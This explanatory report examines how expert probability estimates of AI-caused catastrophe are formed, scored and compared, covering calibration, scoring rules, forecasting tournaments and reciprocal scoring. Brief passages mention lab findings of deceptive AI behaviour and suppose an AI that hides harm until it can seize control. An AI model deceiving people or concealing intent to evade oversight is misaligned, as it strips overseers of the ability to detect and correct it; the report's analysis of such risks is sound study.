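# Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk: how to state them, read them and weigh them

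## How an expert's estimate differs from a calibrated forecast

Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The informal name for such an estimate is p(doom). The term began as an inside joke among online rationalists in the late 2000s, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, and became widely known after an open letter on AI risk in 2023. Published estimates range from 0% to more than 99%, and the mean among AI researchers who answered surveys is about 14%.

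In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The same week Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to estimate the chance (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). A weather service uses similar wording when it announces a 10% chance of rain, but it may not be making the same kind of claim.

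### Credence and frequency

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. An older and more familiar way to read a probability is as a frequency, which is how often something happens in a long run of similar cases. In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. No such records exist for AI and human extinction, so Hubinger's number can't be read as a frequency.

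The degree-of-belief reading does not need a count, and philosophers have made it fairly exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic definition, which uses a betting price. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if a claim turns out true and nothing otherwise. If £10 is the price at which a person would as soon buy the ticket as sell it, her credence in the claim is 10%. (The careful version uses units of utility, since £100 does not matter equally to everyone.) Extinction is awkward to bet on because it is hard to see how a winner could spend the money. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in the UK placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what price the person regards as fair, whether or not she ever bets, but her listeners then have to rely on her own report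 of that price.

A researcher's credences can be inconsistent with each other, and we can check this without waiting to see what happens. Suppose she gives 10% to extinction through an AI system that escapes control, 5% to extinction through people who misuse AI, and 12% to extinction through one or the other, and that the two can't both happen. If she bets at prices that match her credences, a bettor could sell her £100 tickets on the separate routes for £10 and £5, and buy from her a £100 ticket on "either route" for £12. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so she loses £3. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and they call credences coherent when they obey the rules of probability, which makes a Dutch book impossible. She can make hers coherent by raising the 12% to 15% or by cutting the 10% to 7%. Coherence gives her no reason to prefer either change, and a researcher who puts the risk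 at 0.9% can be as coherent as one who puts it at 90%.

A sincere estimate may still be poorly calibrated, and some speakers may not intend the number as an exact report of belief. Hinton told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and gave a number to convey that the danger was serious, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (*辛顿回怼黄仁勋*).

Even a coherent and sincere credence about extinction is untested, and will remain so. If one researcher puts the chance of extinction within the decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%, they give survival 90% and 99%. A listener who trusted them equally at the start should, if humanity survives the decade, favour the second by only about 52% to 48%. Ten years would therefore provide very little evidence about whose estimate was better. If extinction does happen, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Grey and Segerie (2025), in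 *The AI Risk Spectrum*, make the broader point that humanity cannot learn from an existential failure and do better next time. A record of forecasts is one thing such learning would have produced.

### Calibration and scores

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them should happen. The exact number varies by chance. If the events are independent and each has a true chance of 10%, between 12 and 28 will happen about 95% of the time, so a count of 50 would suggest poor calibration, but 24 would not.

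Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, when a superforecaster (a person with a top record in past forecasting tournaments) gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, the number is useful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events and roughly 17% of them happened. A calibrated forecast is one from a source whose past probabilities have matched how often the events happened. A subjective estimate is a probability that an expert reports from judgement, without a validated model or a tested record on similar events. Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are subjective estimates. They might be close to the truth, but no record exists that could show whether they are.

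A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. Two such rules are in common use. In both, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

- Brier score = (*p* − *o*)². For a forecast of 10%, this is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Lower is better.
- Logarithmic score = ln(*p*) if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. For the same forecast, this is ln(0.10) = −2.30 if it happens and ln(0.90) = −0.11 if it does not. Closer to zero is better.

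The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules both reward a forecaster for reporting what she believes. If her credence is 10% and she reports 10%, she should expect a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she reports 0% to sound calm or 20% to sound alarmed, she should expect a worse score of 0.10. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize mistaken certainty. If she reports 0% and the event happens, her Brier score is 1, the worst possible, while her logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no later success can offset.

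Brier scores also reflect how well a forecaster tells likelier events from less likely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. Suppose 20 of 200 events happen. One forecaster gave all 200 a 10% chance. Another gave 50% to 40 events, including all 20 that happened, and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has an average Brier score of 0.05 and the first has 0.09, where lower is better.

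Measuring calibration requires outcomes. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for testing expert predictions, dealt with vague experts by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that waiting works less well when the forecast is that everyone will die.

### Reference classes and two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster may be able to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened by looking at similar events that have. A reference class is the set of past events that the forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a base rate. A car insurer might start with all the drivers in one city and then narrow the set by age and type of car. Even here, no single class is the only possible choice. The philosopher Alan Hájek writes in his *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023) that the right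 class for a question such as how long he will live depends on all the relevant evidence, and that it is unclear what counts as relevant without already appealing to probabilities.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that the choice of data might change an estimate of a driver's accident risk by something like 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI extinction, the paper lists the reference classes that people have tried: extinctions of animal species, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. It argues that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. It acknowledges that the difference from ordinary forecasting is one of degree. Tetlock has defended reference classes even for events that looked unique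 at the time, such as a Greek exit from the euro, which he would compare with other broken negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements.

Using past technologies, the most obvious reference class, raises a further problem. None of them has wiped out humanity, but anyone alive to check would find the same, however dangerous some of them had been.

An estimate of AI risk rests largely on what people know and don't know about the subject. Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic, and chance variation that remains even when a person understands the process aleatory. For example, one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody has looked to see which. The right credence in heads on the first toss is 50% for both coins. After each has been tossed once, the right credence in heads on the next toss is still 50%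 for the fair coin, but it is 0% or 100% for the trick coin.

Much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from things researchers don't know but could in principle find out, such as whether a given method would keep a system much smarter than people under control. Some also comes from chance, in accidents and the timing of political decisions. An expert whose 10% estimate comes mainly from ignorance should expect it to change, possibly by a lot. The estimate doesn't imply that one world in ten is doomed in the way that one ticket in ten wins a raffle.

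### What can stand behind a probability

Two estimates of 10% can rest on very different kinds of support. The table lists these kinds roughly in order of how easily outsiders can check them, starting with the easiest.

| What backs the number | How someone else can check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | Recount the cases, then compare with next year's | Car insurance rate |
| A tested physical model | Compare the model's predictions with new measurements | Risk of asteroid impact |
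| A forecaster's record on similar questions | Score the past forecasts | Election forecast, which also draws on past polling errors |
| A structured argument | Examine each step and the number given to it | AI extinction estimate built from stages |
| Unaided judgement | Ask for reasons; the number itself has no check | AI extinction estimate from gut feeling |

The asteroid row shows that people can responsibly estimate the risk of a catastrophe without a long record of similar events. Because the system is purely physical, they can combine past observations with well-tested physics. Election forecasts are lower in the table because each election is new in some respects and voters are harder to predict than asteroids. Still, forecasters can compare old polls with old results, and they can check this year's forecast against the result on a known date.

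An AI extinction estimate belongs in the last two rows. Hinton put his own in the last row when he told CNN (2026) in August that people who give such probabilities are reporting "their gut feeling", with no good evidence to base it on. A structured argument is better because a critic can say which step she rejects, but it may still leave the final number poorly constrained. The Cosmos Institute essay compares the case with COVID, where epidemiological models used hospital data and were then tested against actual deaths. Laboratory studies have shown that AI models can behave deceptively under certain conditions, but no tested model converts that finding into a probability of extinction. Someone can therefore swap one causal story for another and move the total from 5% to 7.5% without contradicting any data.

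A superforecaster who gives an extinction estimate has a forecasting record, but the third row requires a record on *similar* questions. People disagree about whether skill at political questions that resolve within a year or so carries over to a question about extinction.

### Two ways to misread the number

One mistake is to treat a subjective estimate as a measurement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described odds of 10% or 20% as chilling when "taken at face value". Most people take percentages that way, since most of the percentages they see come from counts or tested models. Averaging the estimates does not solve this problem. A survey mean of 14% is a sound measurement of what the respondents believe, but as an estimate of the risk it rests on whatever grounds they had.

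The opposite mistake is to dismiss the number as meaningless because nobody measured it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's 10% was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, set this remark beside Hinton's own description of such figures as a wild guess, so the two men agree that the number has no scientific basis. But earlier that week Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, had reported Huang's own figure for an AI doomsday, "a 0% chance". That is also a credence, and it expresses far more confidence than Hinton's with no better record behind it.

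The Cosmos Institute essay makes the more careful case for dismissal, but it seems to go too far in arguing that a probability gives no information about the world if no outcome could show it to be wrong. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that one can sensibly ask how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence, and that this question isn't about a frequency or anyone's state of mind. Detectives ask it about suspects, in cases that will never recur. Some philosophers doubt that such evidential probabilities exist, and even if they do, nobody has a procedure for working one out in the case of AI. An expert's credence can still rest on claims that experiments do test, such as claims about how a training method affects a model's behaviour, and the expert should revise it when those claims fail.

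According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, Hinton also told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, though fewer people repeated that part of his answer. He has no method that yields 10%, but he can consistently think that some numbers are worse than others. Ignorance alone would not justify an estimate of 10%. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance of an alien landing, and governments reasonably do not plan around one. If AI deserves a higher number than aliens, it is because of particular reasons about AI. A listener can ask an expert for those reasons and judge them, even when the number itself will never be scored.

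## What a forecaster's track record can show

A listener who can't judge an expert's reasons may look instead at how the expert's other predictions turned out. A good record on elections and new technologies is a reason to give more weight to the expert's estimate of AI catastrophe only if skill carries over from questions that resolve (their answers become known) to one that may never resolve.

General forecasting skill exists, and it does not take very long to detect. Superforecasters earned their reputation on topics such as Spanish bond yields during the Greek debt crisis. In Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, a participant in the superforecasting research estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell a consistently accurate forecaster from a lucky one. Participants spent nine months building such a record.

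### Three obstacles

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, doubt that any such record can support an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. They describe three obstacles in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they reissued in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

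The lack of a reference class makes it hard to forecast an event and also hard to judge whether a forecaster's estimate deserves trust. If someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record would give listeners little reason to believe her, because forecasting elections is so different from forecasting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is also too unlike anything in a forecaster's record for that record to be a good reason to trust the estimate.

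A forecaster can have a good overall score and still greatly overestimate rare events. Suppose forecaster A puts AI extinction at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better overall score. A may score better because A is slightly better calibrated on everyday questions, while overestimating rare events by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no scoring rule penalizes this mistake enough.

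The remaining obstacle is that nobody can score a long-range forecast, such as one about 2100, in time to use the score. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers may get around this by scoring forecasters against each other, a method called reciprocal scoring, but they think the other two obstacles would still be there.

### How many forecasts it takes to expose an inflated estimate

The argument about rare events rests on a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Both forecasters know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%. He would give 1% even to an event with a true probability of one in a million, so F is the better forecaster.

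Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with the logarithmic score, F and G would each have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. With the Brier score, each would have to make on the order of a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a systematic overestimate of rare risks from a track record.

These totals seem to depend mostly on the fact that F and G answer different questions. The following recalculation is this report's own and uses the logarithmic score.

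1. *F's lead.* On a question with a true probability *p* below 1%, F's expected score beats G's by *p* ln(*p*/0.01) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.99). The average of this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1% is about 0.0025. Only one question in 100 falls in that range, so F's average lead over all questions is 0.000025.
2. *Different questions.* Even a perfect forecaster's score varies from question to question, with a variance of 0.25. The difference between F's score on one question and G's on another therefore has a variance of 0.5. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the average lead must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference. This requires 1.645² × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025², or about 2 billion questions.
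3. *The same questions.* On 99 questions in 100, F and G now give the same forecast and get the same score, whatever happens. Most of the luck cancels, and the variance of the difference falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025. The number needed is 1.645² × 0.000025 ÷ 0.000025², or about 108,000.
4. *The same questions, all with a true probability below 1%.* F's average lead and the variance are now both about 0.0025. The number needed is 1.645² ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,080.

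The same steps with the Brier score give similar totals once F and G answer the same questions.

| Set-up | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor give it | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, recalculated | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same questions, all below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The top two rows differ because Narayanan and Kapoor wanted only the order of magnitude and left out the constants. The bottom two rows are slightly too low because they were calculated as if luck followed a bell curve. In fact, F loses a lot when an unlikely event happens, and correcting for this adds roughly a quarter.

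Forecasters in a tournament usually answer many of the same questions, so the lower rows are the relevant ones. A thousand questions is still more than most people will ever answer, but G's fault is mild. Forecaster A's is worse and would take fewer questions to detect. If B is right that certain events each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of 300 such events will happen. If A is right that each has a 1% chance, the probability that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Smaller faults take more questions to detect. If G's floor were 0.1% instead of 1%, detecting it would take about 10,800 questions, all with true probabilities below 0.1%.

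So rarity alone doesn't make an inflated estimate undetectable, but the lack of a reference class is still a problem. Testing for inflation would take hundreds or thousands of independent rare events that have already resolved, and they would have to resemble AI extinction for the result to bear on it. A forecaster might show that she does not overestimate the risk of dam failures or bank collapses, but her listeners would still have to decide whether AI extinction is more like a dam failure or an alien landing. The long horizon also remains a problem, because better scores on other questions don't shorten the wait to check a forecast for 2100.

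Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring itself pushes estimates up. They argue that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should rationally report the higher end, because the logarithmic rule penalizes a mistaken 0% so heavily. This seems overstated. Suppose she thinks that 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure. Under both scoring rules, she gets the best score on average by reporting the mean, 3.7%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote that the median, 1%, might better match what we mean by her true belief. But 3.7% is the credence that follows from her own uncertainty, and it is too high only if she has given the 10% figure too much weight.

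### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) directly tests whether accurate forecasters hold any particular view of the long-run risk. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and the institute scored the answers in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

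Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, neither group of individuals beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts beat the individuals by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it also beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

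A forecaster can earn a good short-run record partly by predicting no change. The no-change rule will score well in almost any period without a catastrophe, but it contains no information about whether one is coming, which limits the use of such a record as a guide to catastrophe.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. The first three rows are language-model tests of competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and comprehension of long texts.

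| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How far these four results should shift a listener's trust towards the experts depends on how closely the results are related. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column. Superforecasters would then have given the whole set a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and experts about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by roughly 65 to 1. But a model that is good at competition mathematics is likely to be good at the Olympiad as well. In the extreme case, the other three results always occur if the least likely one, the Olympiad result, does. The chance of the whole set is then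 the chance of the Olympiad result, and the evidence favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or less than 4 to 1. The right ratio is probably somewhere between these two, but nobody knows where.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, so a general bias against new technology would not explain their errors on the AI questions. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Someone who responded to the AI errors by adjusting every technology forecast toward faster progress would have made the hydrogen forecasts worse.

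The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried.

That result is weaker than it may sound, because the participants were similar in skill and there were only 38 questions, when it takes about 100 to separate skill from luck. A measure this noisy could miss a real link between good judgment and a particular view of the risk. Still, the XPT is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who says that the best forecasters have shown the risk to be low or high.

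### Forecasts of AI progress since the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others who get new questions every month. In the preface to the 2026 reissue of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that Narayanan advises LEAP and thinks it extremely valuable. They object to forecasts of extinction, but they accept that a person who has predicted AI milestones well is likely to predict further milestones well.

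Forecasts on one LEAP question from the spring of 2026 already look like another underestimate. The question concerned the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI model can complete with 80% success, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The longest figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The question does not resolve until the end of December, but it will resolve to the year's longest figure, so later results can only raise it.

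Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters, human and automated, have underestimated AI progress every year, and it calls this an anomaly. Its example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which the post counts as a miss. Forecasters usually do best by starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly for the case at hand, but in AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models, may have done better. Some experts disagree that there is anything to explain. They point out that AI capabilities are correlated, so several years of misses might be one large piece of bad luck, after which ordinary methods would work again.

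LEAP's participants have been shifting their views in the direction that would correct their earlier misses. LEAP twice asked them how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 in mid-2025 to 7.89 in spring 2026, and experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

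A track record can help to correct one part of an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of superhuman AI by 2050 and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, for a total of 1%. A listener who thinks she underestimates AI progress might raise the 20% to 60%, which would bring the total to 3%. Her wrong forecasts about mathematics tests give no similar reason to change the 5%, because none of those tests measured whether people could keep such a system under control. A critic might argue that faster progress leaves less time for safety work and so raises the 5% too. That could well be right, but it is a claim about AI that her record doesn't settle.

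Some forecasts about events closer to catastrophe may resolve soon, though the result can depend on how the question is worded. The organisers of the LEAP panel asked when a government would restrict the release of an AI system. A government directive later suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the organisers did not count this because the models had already been released.

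### Paying people to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers to questions that will not resolve in time.

1. An organiser picks a question that nobody can score soon, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
2. She recruits a group of people with good forecasting records, asks each of them privately for a probability, and takes the median. Say it is 3%.
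3. She asks other participants to predict that median, and pays them more the closer they come. If the penalty is the squared distance, a participant who says 4% loses 0.0001 and one who says 10% loses 0.0049.
4. She pays everyone within weeks, because she needs only the median and not the outcome.

Skilled groups can also predict one another's estimates, which gives everyone the same incentive. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest estimates. People who can't communicate need an answer to converge on. If each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural choice is the most accurate answer they can find. A participant who works hard on the question should then expect others who work hard to reach a similar answer.

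Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that do resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to it and others to a standard scoring rule based on the real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is good evidence that people take as much care when the target is other people's forecasts as when it is the real outcome. But measuring accuracy required outcomes, so the test could cover only questions that resolved and for which good evidence was available.

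Reciprocal scoring cannot reveal a mistake that everyone shares, because the outcome is not in its formula. Suppose all the skilled forecasters have read the same few papers, and their median is 3% when a better reading of the evidence would support 30%. A participant who shares their mistake says 3% and loses nothing. One who sees the mistake would lose 0.0729 by saying 30%, so if she cares about the money she will say 3% too. The same thing happens if the better figure is 0.3%.

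Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method assumes participants have no better way to predict the others' estimates than to think hard about the question. Now that the XPT has published its medians, participants can make better predictions by starting from those numbers and adjusting them a little. Later estimates might then move closer together without any new evidence.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Participants who were best at predicting the others' views tended to give lower estimates of the risk, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Better judges may see less danger. But superforecasters, who made up nearly half of the participants and gave lower estimates than the AI experts, may just have been good at predicting people like themselves.

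### Accuracy beyond a few years

Very little research has tested forecasts over decades, because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study, in which Tetlock and colleagues checked probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. They did no better at predicting which national borders would change, and accuracy declined faster over time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

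So expertise can still help after many years, at least on some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. For example, few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any decade, and a new programme usually takes years. AI is a poor candidate for a similar study because forecasters have repeatedly failed to keep up with it over periods of one to three years. The study also provides no evidence about the long-range accuracy of AI forecasters.

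In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for such judgments because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They acknowledge that any gains in knowledge might be limited to a horizon of one to five years, but argue that the effort would still be worthwhile because so many lives are at stake.

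The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. The absence of dramatic AI developments by 2030 would therefore be only weak evidence that the superforecasters' forecasts were better.

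### From small harms to large ones

A more recent idea is to ask about smaller disasters, which would leave survivors who could record them. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), introduced a public dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), on which several leading AI models estimate the chance of various catastrophes. Each model does its own web searches and submits a probability with a short rationale and its main sources, according to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The models repeat this every week, and they also estimate how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected.

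The smallest disasters on the dashboard kill a thousand people or cost £1 billion, and the largest kills a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people). Harford reports that the models estimate the chance of AI causing the largest of these at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. He considers the smaller losses useful because people can observe them and they "might well tell us something about larger risks".

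This inference works well for asteroids because astronomers can extend the relation between size and frequency from thousands of small impacts to larger ones. Suppose we tried the same with AI after a decade in which ten AI disasters each killed at least a thousand people. The largest category on the dashboard is 800,000 times bigger. If the frequency of disasters falls in proportion to the number of deaths, we should expect roughly one disaster of the largest kind every 80,000 decades. If it falls with the square root of the number of deaths, we should expect about one every 90 decades. These estimates differ by a factor of about 900, and ten disasters would barely be enough to tell the two patterns apart.

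Even a well-measured pattern would help only if large AI disasters happen in the same way as small ones. That is plausible for accidents in hospitals or power grids, and perhaps for criminals who use AI to attack computer systems, but much less so for an AI system that deliberately takes control. Such a system might avoid causing visible harm until it was confident of success, in which case a decade without small disasters would give little reassurance. A small disaster could also frighten governments into precautions that make a large one less likely. Small harms should therefore change an estimate mainly where people with high and low estimates expect different numbers of them. If a pessimist and a sceptic both expect two cyberattacks a year, seeing two will not help a listener choose between them.

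The institute describes the best AI models as close to superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of ordinary forecasting questions. Astral Codex Ten goes further and says that specialised systems now equal or beat the top humans. Unlike people, AI forecasters do not get tired, so they could answer the thousand or more rare-event questions needed to catch someone like G. But several models may share a bias, just as several people may, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that they are right.

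The models' record is weaker on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. They did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there told Astral Codex Ten that the models have probably improved but are still behind the top superforecasters. The experts had also found that telling a model to assume rapid AI progress makes it raise all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow. The dashboard's forecasts for faster and slower progress depend on the models' skill at conditional questions.

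The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it forecasts what a particular change would cause rather than what will happen. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times, then compare the model's forecast with the full range of results. The real world is harder to predict than Freeciv, but the experiment should give a first idea of the size of the loss.

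## Fixing the event, the deadline and the conditions

Two people who both say "10%" may have different events in mind. To compare their estimates, we need to know what would have to happen, by when, through what cause, and what each speaker assumes people will do about it. Public statements often leave some of this out. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He named an event and a deadline, but "could" fits both a 1% chance and a 60% chance, and he did not say whether he assumed companies would carry on as they are.

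### What would have to happen

Published estimates cover events ranging from an accident with fifty deaths to human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel two of the questions in the table below between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The XPT figures come from the tournament described by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The last row comes from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which reports on a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

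| Event | Deadline | Who answered, and when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | LEAP panel, May–June 2026 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| One type of AI risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy | Late 2030 | Delphi panel of 272 experts, late 2025 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks, if nobody adds safeguards |
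| AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | XPT participants, 2022 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years | 2100 | Adversarial collaboration, published 2024 | Concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% |

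The deadlines, the respondents and the assumptions all change from row to row, so the last column doesn't show how the risk falls as the disaster gets worse. The statistics also differ, since the LEAP figures are medians and the Delphi figures are means, which a few high answers can pull up. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, the median is 2% and the mean is 9.8%.

The top two rows show how far this can mislead. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that a major harm event, if one happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplied by their 62%, this implies roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% by late 2030 to catastrophe from just one type of risk, "dangerous capabilities", although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The Delphi experts may have been more pessimistic, or they may have been thinking of financial losses, since $100 billion was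 enough to meet the threshold in either study. The Delphi experts could also count harm to democracy or privacy, which LEAP's experts could not. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm and that the thresholds for different kinds may not be equivalent.

Definitions also differ at the extreme end. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, means the death of "literally everyone on the planet", in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The adversarial collaboration also counted a collapse in which the human population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Neither definition would include an outcome in which AI systems took over and kept billions of people comfortable but permanently powerless. The survey behind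 AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* would count it, because its main question about catastrophe covered permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction.

Some precise definitions can't be checked. The million-year condition is clear, but nobody could confirm in 2100 that it had been met. A forecaster who wants her estimate scored would do better to choose something observable, such as the population on a given date, even if it only roughly matches what she fears.

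### By when

The same L.A. Times article gives two deadlines for Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. The summary at the top has "this decade", but the text below has "within the next decade", which is what he wrote. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over the ten years from September 2026 would mean about a 3.4% chance by the end of 2029, and a 10% chance by the end of 2029 would mean about 27% over the ten years. Most people who expect a catastrophe think the yearly risk will rise as AI improves, but the two deadlines make for different claims under almost any assumption about how the risk changes.

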